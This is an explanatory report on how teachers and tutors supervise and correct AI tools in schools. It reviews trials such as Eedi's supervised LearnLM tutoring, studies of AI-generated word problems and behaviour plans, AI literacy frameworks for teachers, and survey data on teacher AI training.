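Only the Chinese word is obviously wrong without context. The draft about the common factor was phrased as a question about what the student had said, so a reader who hadn't seen the student's answer could easily assume the student had made a mistake. Tutors need little mathematics to check such messages, but they have to keep the question and the student's answer in mind.

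The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. Most one-character edits removed an emoji, but the correction from 2 to 3 was one character long too. The 76.4% figure therefore includes that draft among those tutors approved with "minimal edits".

The five errors are the ones that tutors noticed. McKee and colleagues say they audited all 3,617 drafts, but according to their description of the method, they searched for errors only in the 926 that tutors had edited or rewritten. The audit would therefore have missed any error in a message that a tutor approved. The true error rate could be higher than 0.1%, and the share of errors that tutors caught is unknown.

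A second reader could narrow down the error rate among approved messages with fairly little work. If they reread 300 randomly chosen approved messages and found no errors, the rate would probably be below 1%. That would still allow up to about 27 errors in the 2,691 approved messages, five times as many as the audit found.

Missed errors could become more common if each tutor supervises more students. In a role-play after the trial, six tutors took on new chats until they could no longer cope. They managed an average of 3.5 chats at once when LearnLM drafted the messages, compared with 2.3 when they wrote everything themselves. The researchers describe the test as informal, and it didn't measure how carefully the tutors read the drafts.

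### Did the supervision help?

Students did at least as well with supervised LearnLM as with a tutor working alone. The table shows the estimated share of students who answered correctly, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| Outcome | Hint | Tutor alone | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
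| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point advantage on the next topic attracted the most attention. Its 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so supervised LearnLM may have been much better than a tutor alone or slightly worse. The researchers put the probability that it was better at 93.6%. The comparison covers only students who went on to the next topic the same day, as they did after about 70% of supervised sessions and 75% of the others. If LearnLM's questions led some frustrated students to stop, those who remained could make LearnLM look better than it was. But tutors said they had picked up ideas from LearnLM's drafts, and if they used those ideas when working alone, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage.

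No group in the trial used LearnLM without supervision, so the results can't show whether AI is reliable without it. *Research Notes*, from Stanford SCALE, a Stanford University initiative that reviews education research, still takes them to suggest that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". A typical supervised session had about eight turns, and at the average rate of editing, the tutor would have changed about two of them. Nobody knows how students would have done with the unedited versions.

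The edits may not have helped. According to Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, Bibi Groot, one of the leaders of the research, hypothesizes that LearnLM did well because it kept asking students to examine their own reasoning, while tutors working alone tended to identify the misconception and fix it as fast as possible. If that is right, the most common edits may have removed some of what made LearnLM effective. An extra question can expose a lucky guess, but it teaches nothing if the student is fed up and stops trying. The tutors could judge from the conversation whether a student was guessing or fed up, but the trial didn't test whether they judged correctly.

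A future trial could directly measure the value of tutors' judgement. When a tutor edits a draft only for pacing or tone, the platform could randomly send either the original or the edited version, then compare how students do on the next topic. It would always send factual corrections, so that students aren't exposed to known errors.

*Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026) is the registered plan for Eedi's second trial. It called for about 1,200 students, and Eedi's *Launched* gives the number taking part as 1,525, in ten UK schools. One group gets standard materials and another gets a human tutor working alone. Two more get a supervised AI tutor, and in one of these the AI also receives the student's history of results and misconceptions. The trial uses an independent mathematics test and should show whether more information about a student makes an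 AI tutor more effective. If tutors also edit fewer of the drafts written with that history, that would suggest that some of what they add is information rather than judgement. Eedi planned to release results by September 2026, but none seem to have appeared by early December.

In the longer term, the company plans to let the AI run independently and have a human moderator get an alert when a conversation goes off track. The moderator would have to rely on these alerts to find problems. Tutors edited most often because of pacing, but an alert for a student who is quietly losing patience is harder to build than one for wrong mathematics or abusive language.

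Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes a study in which AI mathematics teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that an AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. Both reports suggest that an AI tutor can be accurate but teach mathematics less well than a person, though the tools and settings may differ too much for a direct comparison with LearnLM.

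### Half a coin

Eedi's tutors corrected one short message at a time, while teachers who create their own materials with a chatbot have to specify what they want and check what they get. In *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?*, Walkington, Feng and colleagues watched seven US mathematics teachers use ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) to rewrite problems from their curriculum around students' interests. The teachers, who had about 12 years' experience on average, used 558 prompts to produce 143 problems for their seventh-graders.

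After the first request for each problem, the teachers sent 415 further prompts. Many of these replaced one cultural reference with another, such as a different brand of crisps. Others corrected the output. Of the 415 prompts, 92 were about unrealistic numbers or quantities, 64 about unrealistic situations, 27 about readability and 16 about the difficulty or clarity of the mathematics, with some prompts falling into more than one category. One teacher pointed out that nobody can have half a coin. Another asked for a driver to obey the speed limit, after ChatGPT had changed the plane in a problem to a car but kept the plane's speed. A third objected that 12-year-olds don't buy curtain rods, and ChatGPT changed the rods to posters.

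A word problem that involves half a coin has a subtler fault than a wrong sum, because the calculation can be correct while the story is absurd. A teacher who only solves the problem to check the answer would miss it. Pedagogical content knowledge matters here too, because a fraction that is harmless in a problem about pizza can make a problem about coins meaningless. A student who notices may conclude that mathematics doesn't have to make sense.

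Teachers were less able to check details of their students' hobbies. Some asked ChatGPT, for example, whether esports has an app or what a YouTube subscription costs. This may work for simple facts, but the teacher is still relying on a chatbot to check AI output. Walkington and colleagues suggest that teachers may be less critical of the output when they know little about an interest. Asking a student would often be quicker and more reliable.

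Students cared about different things. Their written comments mostly said whether they liked the topic or the particular reference, and one student rejected a problem because they didn't play Roblox. Only 13 comments identified an unrealistic situation, and five an unrealistic number. These low counts don't show that the teachers' corrections were unnecessary, because the students saw only corrected problems and there was no comparison group that saw uncorrected ones.

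Problems that took three to five prompts seemed to get slightly better ratings from students than those that took fewer or more. Some revision may help, up to a point, or the problems that needed the most prompts may have been the hardest ones, which students liked less. Each problem took about four minutes on average. The teachers had two hours of training that covered bias and readability, and they explained their decisions aloud to two researchers as they worked, so they probably checked more carefully than most teachers planning lessons at home.

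### What happened in Turkey

A larger trial shows what happened to students when teachers used an AI tool without that kind of attention, but it can't show what the teachers changed. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, June 2026) reports a ten-week experiment in a private school chain in Turkey in spring 2025. The analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 schools.

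*The Classroom AI Reality Check* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 85 whole subject departments to three groups because colleagues often share materials. The first group carried on as usual. The second got an AI teaching assistant based on GPT-4o and linked to official curriculum materials, with an hour of training. The third got the same tool and training, plus weekly reminders. Barshay (2026) notes in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* that teachers in the first group could still use other AI tools. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering this tool, which may differ from the effect of using AI compared with using none.

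Students whose teachers had the tool found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The drop was larger for students whose teachers already used AI heavily. Average exam results didn't change significantly, but Kirschner reports in *Efficient ≠ Good* that achievement fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183 among students of teachers whom the researchers classed as lower-performing.

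The achievement scores came from external exams, so a change in teachers' marking can't explain the drop. But two features of the measurement make it hard to say who was harmed. Many students scored near the top of the exam, which could hide a loss among the strongest classes. The researchers also identified lower-performing teachers by comparing their students' earlier results with those of other teachers' students in the same department, so a good teacher with a weak class could count as lower-performing. The harm may have come from something about those students, such as not having knowledge that the AI's materials assumed.

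Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the AI's output as a first draft and adapt it, while weaker teachers may use it unchanged. The conversation logs are consistent with this. About two thirds of the conversations were about producing materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams, and only 16% were about instructional support, such as help with misconceptions or feedback. The median conversation had two teacher prompts, whereas teachers in Walkington's study used an average of nearly four on a single word problem.

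The logs don't show what teachers did next, though. One teacher might copy a worksheet into another program and spend an hour rewriting it, while another prints it unread, and both would leave the same record. The researchers didn't observe lessons or analyse the materials teachers used. A median for all teachers also doesn't show that the weaker ones revised less. Researchers could test Sungu's explanation by saving both the AI's draft and the version students received, as Eedi's platform did, and checking whether lightly edited materials were associated with lower scores.

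Sungu suggests that motivation fell because AI-generated materials lose the teacher's personal voice and become uniform, though this is also a conjecture. It fits the tone edits in the Eedi trial, where tutors added personal touches and removed emojis that one of them thought students would see as fake. Kirschner argues that choosing examples and anticipating misconceptions is central to teaching, so a teacher who leaves this to AI understands the lesson less well. Such a teacher might also lose some of the skill needed to correct the AI.

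Earlier studies were more encouraging. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed the strongest research available by October 2025 and concluded that AI saved teachers time on lesson preparation without lowering lesson quality. Both findings could be true, since students can find a well-planned lesson boring. By November, the number of causal studies had risen from 20 to 52, according to Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), but research on tools for students grew fastest. Evidence on tools for teachers is still thin, and the Turkish result needs to be repeated with current models, which are much more capable than GPT-4o.

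### Faults that a single text doesn't show

In August 2025 Common Sense Media (2025), a US organisation that reviews technology for families and schools, rated AI assistants for teachers a "moderate risk". Its assessment covered Google's Gemini in Classroom, Khanmigo's teacher assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool. Education Week (2025) reported that the tools produced activities with harmful stereotypes, presented misinformation as fact and gave sanitised accounts of historical events. A teacher who knows the history can find such faults by reading the text.

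Other problems were visible only when testers compared the behaviour plans that Gemini and MagicSchool wrote for students with different names. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that the tools recommended more punitive measures for students with names typical of Black Americans. Students with names typical of white Americans got plans focused on calming the situation, while the others got "immediate" responses. The companies said they couldn't reproduce the findings, according to Privacy International's piece of the same title.

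A teacher normally asks for one plan for one student. The plan may call for an immediate response to disruption, which can be reasonable, and nothing in it shows that the AI would have written a gentler plan if the student had a different name. The teacher may improve the wording and remove a step that won't work, but still give the student a harsher plan than a classmate would have received.

A teacher can check a tool for bias by submitting the same request with a different name, but one comparison proves very little because chatbots often give different answers to the same request. In an invented example, a tool recommends punishment in 50% of plans for Black students and 30% of plans for white students. If a teacher requests one plan of each kind, there is a 50% chance that the two will differ on punishment. With an unbiased tool that recommends punishment in 40% of plans for everyone,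 the chance would be 48%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias by the usual statistical standard, someone would need about 93 plans for each group. A district or a software company can generate and compare that many, but a teacher can't reasonably be expected to.

To correct for such bias, teachers need to know how the tool behaves on the task in question, because making the output gentler isn't always the right fix. Eedi's newsletter describes a Stanford study in which an AI tool that knew students' ethnicity gave Black students more praise and softer feedback on their writing than it gave white students. A teacher might need to soften the response in a behaviour plan but add the criticism that the AI left out of essay feedback.

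A more practical precaution is for the teacher to leave out the student's name and add it afterwards. Eedi says it now tells its AI tutor what students know but not their name, age, gender or ethnicity. Leaving out the name removes only the most direct clue. A description of a student's neighbourhood or way of speaking may suggest the same thing, and the teacher's own account of an incident may be biased. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers to review everything, and to avoid using AI for behaviour plans and for the individual plans that set out support for disabled students. Avoiding AI for these plans is safer than relying on review, because a review of one plan can miss problems.

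What a teacher needs in order to find a fault varies widely:

| What reveals the fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The text alone | Half a coin in a word problem |
| The text beside the student's work | A message that misreports the student's answer |
| The text beside its source | A problem about a girl and a boy that ChatGPT changed to two boys |
| Knowledge of the student | Another question for a student who has lost patience |
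| Many outputs for different students | Harsher behaviour plans for some names |
| Students' responses over a term | Lessons that students find less interesting |

Software can make some of these checks easier by displaying the original problem or the student's answer next to the draft. On the last check, even a teacher who surveys the class is unlikely to spot the problem. With 30 students, the average motivation score has a margin of error of about 0.36 standard deviations, more than three times the fall in the Turkish trial. Researchers would need about 1,300 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, and more after accounting for classmates sharing a teacher.

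## How much technical knowledge does a teacher need?

When experienced tutors corrected an AI's messages to students, they mostly changed the pacing and tone, which took no knowledge of how a language model works. But a teacher who misreads a detector's score can accuse an honest student of cheating. The knowledge and skills people need to use, question and judge AI systems are called *AI literacy*, and schools have to decide how much of it to expect of someone who trained to teach history or French. Educators debated a similar question when computers first reached schools.

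### The argument over programming

In 1972 Arthur Luehrmann, a physicist at Dartmouth College, gave a talk called *Should the Computer Teach the Student, or Vice-Versa?* He imagined a society that had just invented writing and used it only to deliver lessons, without teaching students to write. He argued that schools that used computers only to drill students were making the same mistake. In *Computer Literacy: What Should It Be?* (1981), he wrote that computer-literate people can make a computer do what they want, which at the time meant writing programs. Ronald Anderson, Daniel Klassen and David Johnson replied in the same journal with a broader definition that also included knowing what people use computers for and how computers affect society.

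In *Mindstorms* (1980), the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert described children using Logo, a language in which typed commands move a "turtle" that draws. A child who wanted a house and got a triangle in the wrong place had to work out which command was wrong. Papert hoped programming would teach children to treat mistakes as things to find and fix. The same attitude would help a teacher who checks software, because anyone who has debugged a program knows that a computer can follow its instructions perfectly and still produce the wrong result.

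Roy Pea and Midian Kurland, at Bank Street College of Education in New York, doubted that programming improved thinking in general. In one of their studies, students who had spent a year with Logo were no better than others at planning a set of classroom chores. Papert objected that such experiments treated Logo as if it had a fixed effect, when the results depended on how people taught with it.

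The outcome mattered to teachers because they would have to learn programming to teach it. The pressure to learn it eased as word processors and spreadsheets made computers useful to people who couldn't program. *A Nation at Risk*, a 1983 report by a US federal commission, recommended that every high school student take half a year of computer science to learn to understand and use computers, but it didn't mention programming. Programming later returned as a school subject. England has required it from age five since 2014, so primary teachers there have had to learn some, but a secondary geography teacher can still do without it.

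Pea and Kurland tested planning, not whether people who can program are better at noticing a computer's mistakes. The case that they are was probably stronger in 1981 than it is now. Someone who wrote a 40-line BASIC program could read every line and find the faulty one. A language model calculates its output from billions of numbers set through training, so there is no faulty line for a teacher to find behind a bad grade. Programming experience is more helpful with software that follows explicit rules, such as a tutoring program that moves students on when its estimate reaches 0.95.

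### Technology joined to subject and teaching

Lee Shulman argued in the 1980s that, besides knowing their subject and how to teach, teachers need pedagogical content knowledge, which joins the two. In 2006, Punya Mishra and Matthew Koehler, then both at Michigan State University, added technology. As *AI Competencies for Teaching* (Ober, Tenison and colleagues, 2026) explains, their framework, now called TPACK (technological pedagogical content knowledge), treats good teaching with technology as a blend of knowledge about the subject, teaching and technology. A workshop that covers only which buttons to press leaves out how to use the software in a lesson.

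In the study of personalised mathematics problems, ChatGPT changed the plane in a problem to a car but kept the plane's speed. A teacher only had to know how fast cars go to catch this error. But a teacher who also knew that chatbots sometimes change a problem's story without changing its numbers would check the quantities whenever the setting changed. That habit draws on both mathematics and experience with the tool, and a course on only one of them might not teach it.

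TPACK doesn't specify how much technical knowledge is enough. Mishra and Koehler's 2006 examples included installing software, connecting devices and archiving documents, few of which would help a teacher judge an AI's output. They expected such skills to become outdated and argued that the ability to learn new technologies would remain important.

Researchers who have adapted TPACK to AI disagree about how deep a teacher's technical knowledge should be. As Ober and colleagues describe it, Celik's 2023 version defines the technological part as "knowledge of AI tools and how to operate them", and adds ethics. Chiu's 2025 version gives more weight to how AI systems work and how developers build them, and adds the skill of combining AI with one's own judgement. In a Korean study that Ober and colleagues cite, 67 elementary teachers answered a survey and 13 gave interviews. Many felt weakest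 in the technological and ethical parts. These self-ratings show where teachers feel unprepared, which may not be where they miss errors.

### What the current standards include

UNESCO's *AI Competency Framework for Teachers* (2024) lists 15 competencies, one for each of five aspects at three levels ("Acquire", "Deepen" and "Create"). The aspects are a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI foundations and applications, AI pedagogy, and AI for professional learning. Only AI foundations and applications is mainly technical. Its three competencies, from lowest level to highest, are "Basic AI techniques and applications", "Application skills" and "Creating with AI". According to Ober and colleagues, UNESCO expects even teachers who are not computing specialists to understand basic ideas such as data, algorithms and how models behave.

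The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), usually called the AILit Framework, is for primary and secondary school students. The final version came out in June 2026 and has 19 competences. The May 2025 draft had 22, according to Webb, Bower and colleagues (2026) in *Thematic Working Group 5*, the report of an international group of education researchers. Rowe (2026), who announced the final version, writes that it adds example lessons, some of which need no computer, and three levels of progress for each competence. The framework isn't a standard for teachers, but they will have to teach from it. The OECD's PISA study will test students' media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029.

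The ETS report by Ober and colleagues draws on UNESCO's framework and three other approaches to propose six areas of competence for teachers: AI as subject matter, AI technology, teaching with AI, ethics, professional judgement and continued learning. The authors all work for ETS, one of them in its teacher-licensing test business, Praxis, so the company could benefit if states decide to test these competencies.

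The table compares the technical demands at each end of the range.

| Standard | Written for | A basic technical item | One of the most demanding items |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Teachers | "Basic AI techniques and applications" | "Creating with AI" |
| AILit Framework | Students | "AI systems may produce different outputs in response to the same input" | Judging how a dataset's size, features and biases affect a model |
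| Ober and colleagues | Teachers | "functional understanding of how AI systems operate" | "diagnosing why AI outputs may differ across tools or contexts" |

UNESCO's highest level involves making things with AI, and according to Ober and colleagues it can include customising systems. "Shape AI", the most technical part of the AILit Framework, includes designing and improving AI systems. Ober and colleagues mostly describe teachers as people who choose, interpret and reject what AI produces. Diagnosing why two tools give different answers can be very hard, even for the companies that make them, but a teacher can usually manage by knowing only that the answers may differ.

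Ober and colleagues leave open whether a standard should give every teacher the same conceptual understanding or vary the depth by role and subject. They also distinguish AI as a tool, as content to teach, and as part of the world students live in. Much of the disagreement about depth seems to come from combining the first two. In an advanced AILit lesson, students survey their class about a pet and compare the results with those from the whole school to see how the size and diversity of a dataset can change what an AI system recommends. A teacher needs to understand sampling to lead that lesson well, but not to notice that a grading program has overlooked a paragraph.

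The standards treat overriding mostly as a matter of judgement. One AILit competence is to "evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected". At the basic level, students compare an AI's solution to a mathematics problem with the method their teacher taught. At the intermediate level, they check an AI's restaurant recommendations for a tourist against other sources, and at the advanced level they argue about which AI account of a historical event to use. Students in all of these lessons have something to check the AI's output against, which a teacher judging a mastery estimate or a dropout score often lacks. Ober and colleagues mention overriding under teaching with AI and under professional judgement, which includes a willingness to question recommendations and resist a tool's default settings.

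None of this shows that teachers who meet a standard catch more errors. More than 2,000 people commented on the AILit draft, and educators made up 41% of those who answered its survey. This response is good evidence that schools find the framework acceptable, but it doesn't measure how many errors teachers catch. Ober and colleagues acknowledge that such competencies remain "empirically underspecified" until someone describes how teachers put them into practice.

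### The case for operating skill and teaching expertise

The least technical view is that a teacher needs to know the subject, the students and where to find the controls. The tutors who supervised Eedi's AI are good evidence for this, because every factual error they are known to have caught could be found by reading the AI's message alongside the question and the student's answer. The teacher in Lowell who noticed the wrong MCAS scores only had to compare them with the essays.

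An invented case in Ober and colleagues' report supports the same view, although they use it to illustrate AI competencies. Six mathematics teachers at a middle school notice that some students' answers to word problems are polished but conceptually wrong, and that these students can't explain how they got them. Other students write clumsier answers with sounder ideas and can explain their method. Some of the teachers suspect that students used AI for the polished work. The teachers notice the problem because they know what a student who understands fractions should be able to explain, and they could use the same knowledge to spot an answer copied from a textbook without understanding.

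Requiring more technical knowledge also leaves teachers less time for other training. A mathematics teacher who spends an hour on how neural networks learn has one less hour to study how students misunderstand ratios, and knowing that helps with both the software's errors and ordinary teaching.

This view is weak because teachers will form beliefs about how software works whether or not anyone teaches them. In the study of TC-MAG, one teacher reasoned that the AI was using the correct rubric, so its mark was probably correct. The teacher knew the subject and could work the controls, but misunderstood how the program could fail. Someone who reads "98% AI" as a 98% chance of guilt makes a similar mistake, and knowing more about essay writing won't correct it.

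### The case for knowing how systems fail

A *working model* of a program's failures is a rough idea of what information the program uses, what it leaves out, what its output means and where it tends to go wrong. A teacher can have one without being able to build or repair the program. Webb and colleagues compare this knowledge to knowing how a car works. Drivers may not need it on an ordinary day, but it can be crucial when the car breaks down, and ignorance can endanger other people too. The analogy supports only limited technical knowledge, since a driver should know that wet brakes grip badly and that a warning light can fail, but can leave the engine to a mechanic.

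In practice, a working model mainly helps teachers see where to look for errors. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a program grades 100 essays, 20 of which are dim photographs of handwriting. It gets six of those 20 wrong and only two of the other 80. As in the simple model of review, a teacher who checks the grades catches 60% of the wrong ones and spoils 5% of the right ones.

| What the teacher checks | Essays checked | Wrong grades left, on average |
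|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8 |
| All the essays | 100 | 7.8 |
| Only the dim photographs | 20 | 5.1 |

Checking everything hardly helps, because the teacher changes about four correct grades to wrong ones among the 80 clear essays and fixes about one wrong grade. Checking only the photographs takes a fifth of the work and leaves about a third fewer wrong grades. The improvement in the last row comes entirely from knowing that this program grades faint handwriting poorly, not from better marking by the teacher. Swanson learned this from students' complaints, and a school could put it on a single page.

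Knowing whether a program tends to be too generous or too strict is as useful to a teacher as knowing where it makes errors. The Michigan trial suggested that a program that is too generous needs closer checking than one that is too strict.

A teacher's working model of a program can also do harm if it is wrong. A teacher who believes that a program always undermarks creative essays may raise grades that were fair, and will rarely find out, because nobody rechecks most overrides. Teachers who base their model only on errors they have noticed will also tend to miss the less obvious kinds. The best information about how a program fails therefore comes from someone who has compared its output with independent marks.

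### The case for being able to inspect the system

The most demanding view is that teachers need enough data and computing knowledge to examine a system themselves. Without it, they can't see some of the worst faults, such as the skewed dropout scores in Wisconsin. A teacher who can't inspect a program has to rely on the company that sells it, which has an incentive to understate its errors.

Luehrmann's argument that people who only receive what a computer produces depend on those who decide what it does also applies to teachers. Ober and colleagues warn that unprepared teachers may avoid useful tools or hand too much of their judgement to systems whose workings they can't see. The AILit Framework includes evaluating AI systems with "defined criteria, expected outcomes, test cases and user feedback". If 16-year-olds can learn to do this, their teachers presumably can too.

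Much of this inspection requires less computing skill than it sounds. To find out whether a warning system treats two groups of students differently, someone needs its past scores, the students' later outcomes and a spreadsheet. Programming helps when a test involves sending hundreds of slightly different requests to a chatbot, but a good coding assistant can write most of the program. The harder part is the statistical work of deciding what to compare, collecting enough cases and recognising when a difference is probably due to chance.

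Technical knowledge alone doesn't give a teacher the data needed to find faults in an automated system. Companies usually keep the inner workings of their software secret, and a class of 30 is too small to reveal most differences between groups of students. Training every teacher to inspect these systems would therefore be expensive and reveal few faults. One trained person in a district, with access to the records, could find many more.

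### Which errors need which knowledge?

The table sets out the least knowledge that would reveal each type of error, and who could have that knowledge if the teacher doesn't.

| Type of error | Least knowledge that would reveal it | Least technical view that covers it | Who else could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual slip | The subject, and the question or source the text refers to | Operating skill and teaching expertise | A colleague in the same subject |
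| Wrong pacing | How the student got the answers, and that "mastered" is an estimate | Working model of failures | An assistant who watches the student, or a company that checks for guessing |
| Harsh grade | The subject and the rubric | Operating skill and teaching expertise | A second marker |
| False accusation | How the student wrote the work, and that a flag is not the probability of guilt | Working model of failures | A district adviser, for the detector's error rates |
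| Bias across students | How the outputs for many similar students compare | Ability to inspect the system | The district, the company or an outside tester |
| Outdated or missing data | Which records the system uses, and their date | Working model of failures | The school's data manager |

Some rows could reasonably go elsewhere. A good teacher may see that a student is guessing without knowing how the program estimates mastery, although knowing that it is an estimate helps the teacher decide how far to correct it. Anyone who rereads an essay can see that its grade is too harsh. But if a program marks a whole year group half a point too low, the error looks more like bias, because no single grade seems wrong and someone has to compare many grades to find it.

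Having the right knowledge also doesn't guarantee that a teacher will use it. The Greek teachers had a list of which answers were correct, yet on average about half of the error in the harsh marks remained. The table therefore shows the minimum a teacher must know to find an error, but gives little indication of how often a teacher with that knowledge will notice it.

The standards should cover outdated data more fully. A teacher will often have newer information than the program, such as a student's recovery from an illness, but has to know that the program lacks it. Otherwise the teacher may assume that the warning already reflects that information and defer to the program. A date next to each score would solve much of this problem without any training.

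The last column matters because schools can pass on some kinds of knowledge to teachers more easily than others. A district can measure a detector's error rates once and print them on every report, but nobody can do the same for what a teacher saw when a student crossed out an answer and started again. If a school has to choose what each teacher must know personally, it makes sense to start with what only the teacher can find out, and to supply the rest.

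Some newer frameworks do spread the work this way. Ober and colleagues describe separate readiness guides for school leaders and districts from aiEDU, an American nonprofit, which cover matters such as choosing and buying software. The AILit Framework's German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), states that teachers can't carry the responsibility for AI literacy alone. But it also calls for educators to interpret predictions about students carefully and question whether they are fair. A teacher can question fairness by asking for the results broken down by group. The teacher needs to know that such results can exist and be able to read a simple table, but someone else should do the calculations.

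This division of knowledge worked in Massachusetts, where a teacher noticed that scores were wrong and the company found the cause. A course in machine learning would not have helped the teacher notice the errors or find their cause.

### Which technical facts last?

Any technical knowledge that schools ask of teachers has to remain useful when the software changes. The OECD and European Union want their framework's basic competences to support AI literacy that "endures as technologies emerge". Webb and colleagues similarly recommend teaching what types of AI can and can't do, rather than how to use particular tools. Both approaches are sensible, but knowledge of what AI can't do may also become outdated quickly.

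The most durable facts are about the relation between a program's output and the world:

- **Fluent text can be false.** A model can write a smooth sentence about something that never happened. Better models do this less often, but a reader still can't tell from the smoothness of a sentence whether it is true.
- **A score is an estimate.** A mastery percentage or dropout score depends on the data someone collected and the assumptions someone made. More accurate programs produce better estimates, which can still be wrong about a particular student.
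- **A program can use only the information it has.** No improvement to a grading model will tell it that a student wrote the essay in a hospital waiting room, unless somebody enters that.
- **An error rate applies to the kind of work on which someone measured it.** A detector that does well on admissions essays in English may do badly on short answers in Kazakh.

Facts about what the software gets wrong become outdated much faster. In 2023, teachers could learn that AI detectors wrongly flagged most essays by non-native English speakers. This is no longer true of the best detectors, and a teacher who still believes it might dismiss a flag that should be discussed with the student. Lists of words that chatbots overuse go out of date as companies change their models and students learn to remove the words. Button locations and tricks for getting better answers from a chatbot also change.

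Even a new standard can include claims about AI that won't last. The final AILit Framework lists as knowledge the claim that AI can simulate but lacks "ethical reasoning, critical thinking, context and originality". Current models do work that is hard to describe that way, and distinguishing real from simulated reasoning does little to help teachers find mistakes. The known factual errors in Eedi's trial included a miscopied answer and a wrong count. A teacher who expected an AI to fail mainly at originality might read its argument closely but not check its numbers.

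Short-lived facts are still worth knowing because teachers often need them to decide what to check. Knowing that a grading program makes more errors on dim photographs is useful until the company fixes the problem. Suppose an update reduces the errors on the 20 dimly photographed essays from six to an average of 0.5, and leaves two errors among the other 80. If the teacher keeps checking the photographed essays as before, about 3.2 grades will be wrong in total, compared with 2.5 if nobody checked, because the checks now introduce more errors than they correct.

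Facts that stay true can also change in importance. Fluent text can still be false, but if only one message in a thousand contains a factual error, a teacher who is deeply suspicious of every message will waste time and probably spoil some good ones. A teacher can learn once that errors are possible, but the school has to measure how common they are each time the software changes, so teachers need to know when it changes.

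### Confidence without vigilance

One objection to AI literacy is that it may make teachers more confident without making them more watchful. The Greek grading experiment gives some reason to worry, since teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly did not appear less likely to defer to a harsh AI mark. Studies outside schools have had mixed results.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task with advice from an AI or a person. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. If teachers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could move some of them from trusting AI too little to trusting it too much. But the study compared different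 people at one time, so it doesn't show what happens when the same person learns more.

Daniela Fernandes and colleagues reported a similar problem in *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026). They had 246 people solve logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Participants overestimated their own scores by about four points out of 20, and those with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately. However, participants rated their own AI literacy, so the measure may partly reflect general confidence.

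Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it, partly because it seemed magical to them. Learning how AI works might therefore remove some misplaced awe. But a teacher who is less keen to use AI isn't necessarily better at catching its errors, and may have little choice about using it if the school has already bought the software.

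These results are compatible if general knowledge about AI mostly changes how willing people are to rely on it. In signal detection terms, it would shift a teacher's criterion but barely change sensitivity. Knowing that language models predict the next word may make a teacher more suspicious or more relaxed, but it doesn't help the teacher tell which of 30 grades is wrong. To do that, the teacher needs to know the subject, such as economics or fractions, the student, or the program's record on that kind of work.

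That is a reason to be wary of treating teachers' confidence as a measure of success. Ober and colleagues describe confidence as both a result of competence and a condition for using AI well, and argue that teachers need it to reject a recommendation. Confidence does matter, because a teacher who feels ignorant about technology may assume that the machine must be right. But that teacher needs confidence in their own judgement of the student's work, which is different from feeling at ease with AI. A survey question about whether teachers are "confident using AI" doesn't separate the two, so scores could rise while teachers catch fewer errors.

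## What training prepares teachers to correct machines?

An AI course can make teachers more confident without helping them catch more errors, so it matters what the course has them practice. Suppose a school buys a program that marks essays. In *tool training*, teachers learn to upload essays, enter a rubric and release grades. In *general AI training*, they learn how language models produce text, where bias comes from and what the school allows. In *oversight training*, they review essays the program has marked, including some it is known to have marked wrongly, then find out which mistakes they caught and which correct grades they wrongly changed. Many teachers have now had tool training or general AI training, but oversight training barely seems to exist.

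### How many teachers have had AI training?

The broadest figures come from TALIS, an international survey of teachers that the OECD ran in 2024. The OECD's *Developing teacher expertise* reports that an average of 38% of lower secondary teachers had some professional learning on AI in the previous year, ranging from 9% in France to 76% in Singapore. More teachers reported a high need for training in AI (29%) than in any other topic. Almost 20% reported a need for AI training but had received none.

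More recent figures come from the United States, where a presidential order in April 2025 called for comprehensive AI training for teachers. Heubeck (2026), in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*, reports three national surveys. The share of teachers who had received no AI training fell from almost 60% in October 2024 to 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 42% the following winter. In the latest survey, 22% had attended several sessions and 9% had ongoing training. The remaining 27% or so had presumably attended only one session.

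According to RAND surveys reported by Education Week (2025), 48% of school districts had trained teachers on AI by the autumn of 2024, up from 23% a year earlier, and nearly three quarters would have done so by the autumn of 2025 if they kept to their plans. In 2024 the figure was 67% for low-poverty districts and 39% for high-poverty ones, according to K-12 Dive. These percentages probably overstate how many teachers took part, since a district could answer yes after one optional workshop.

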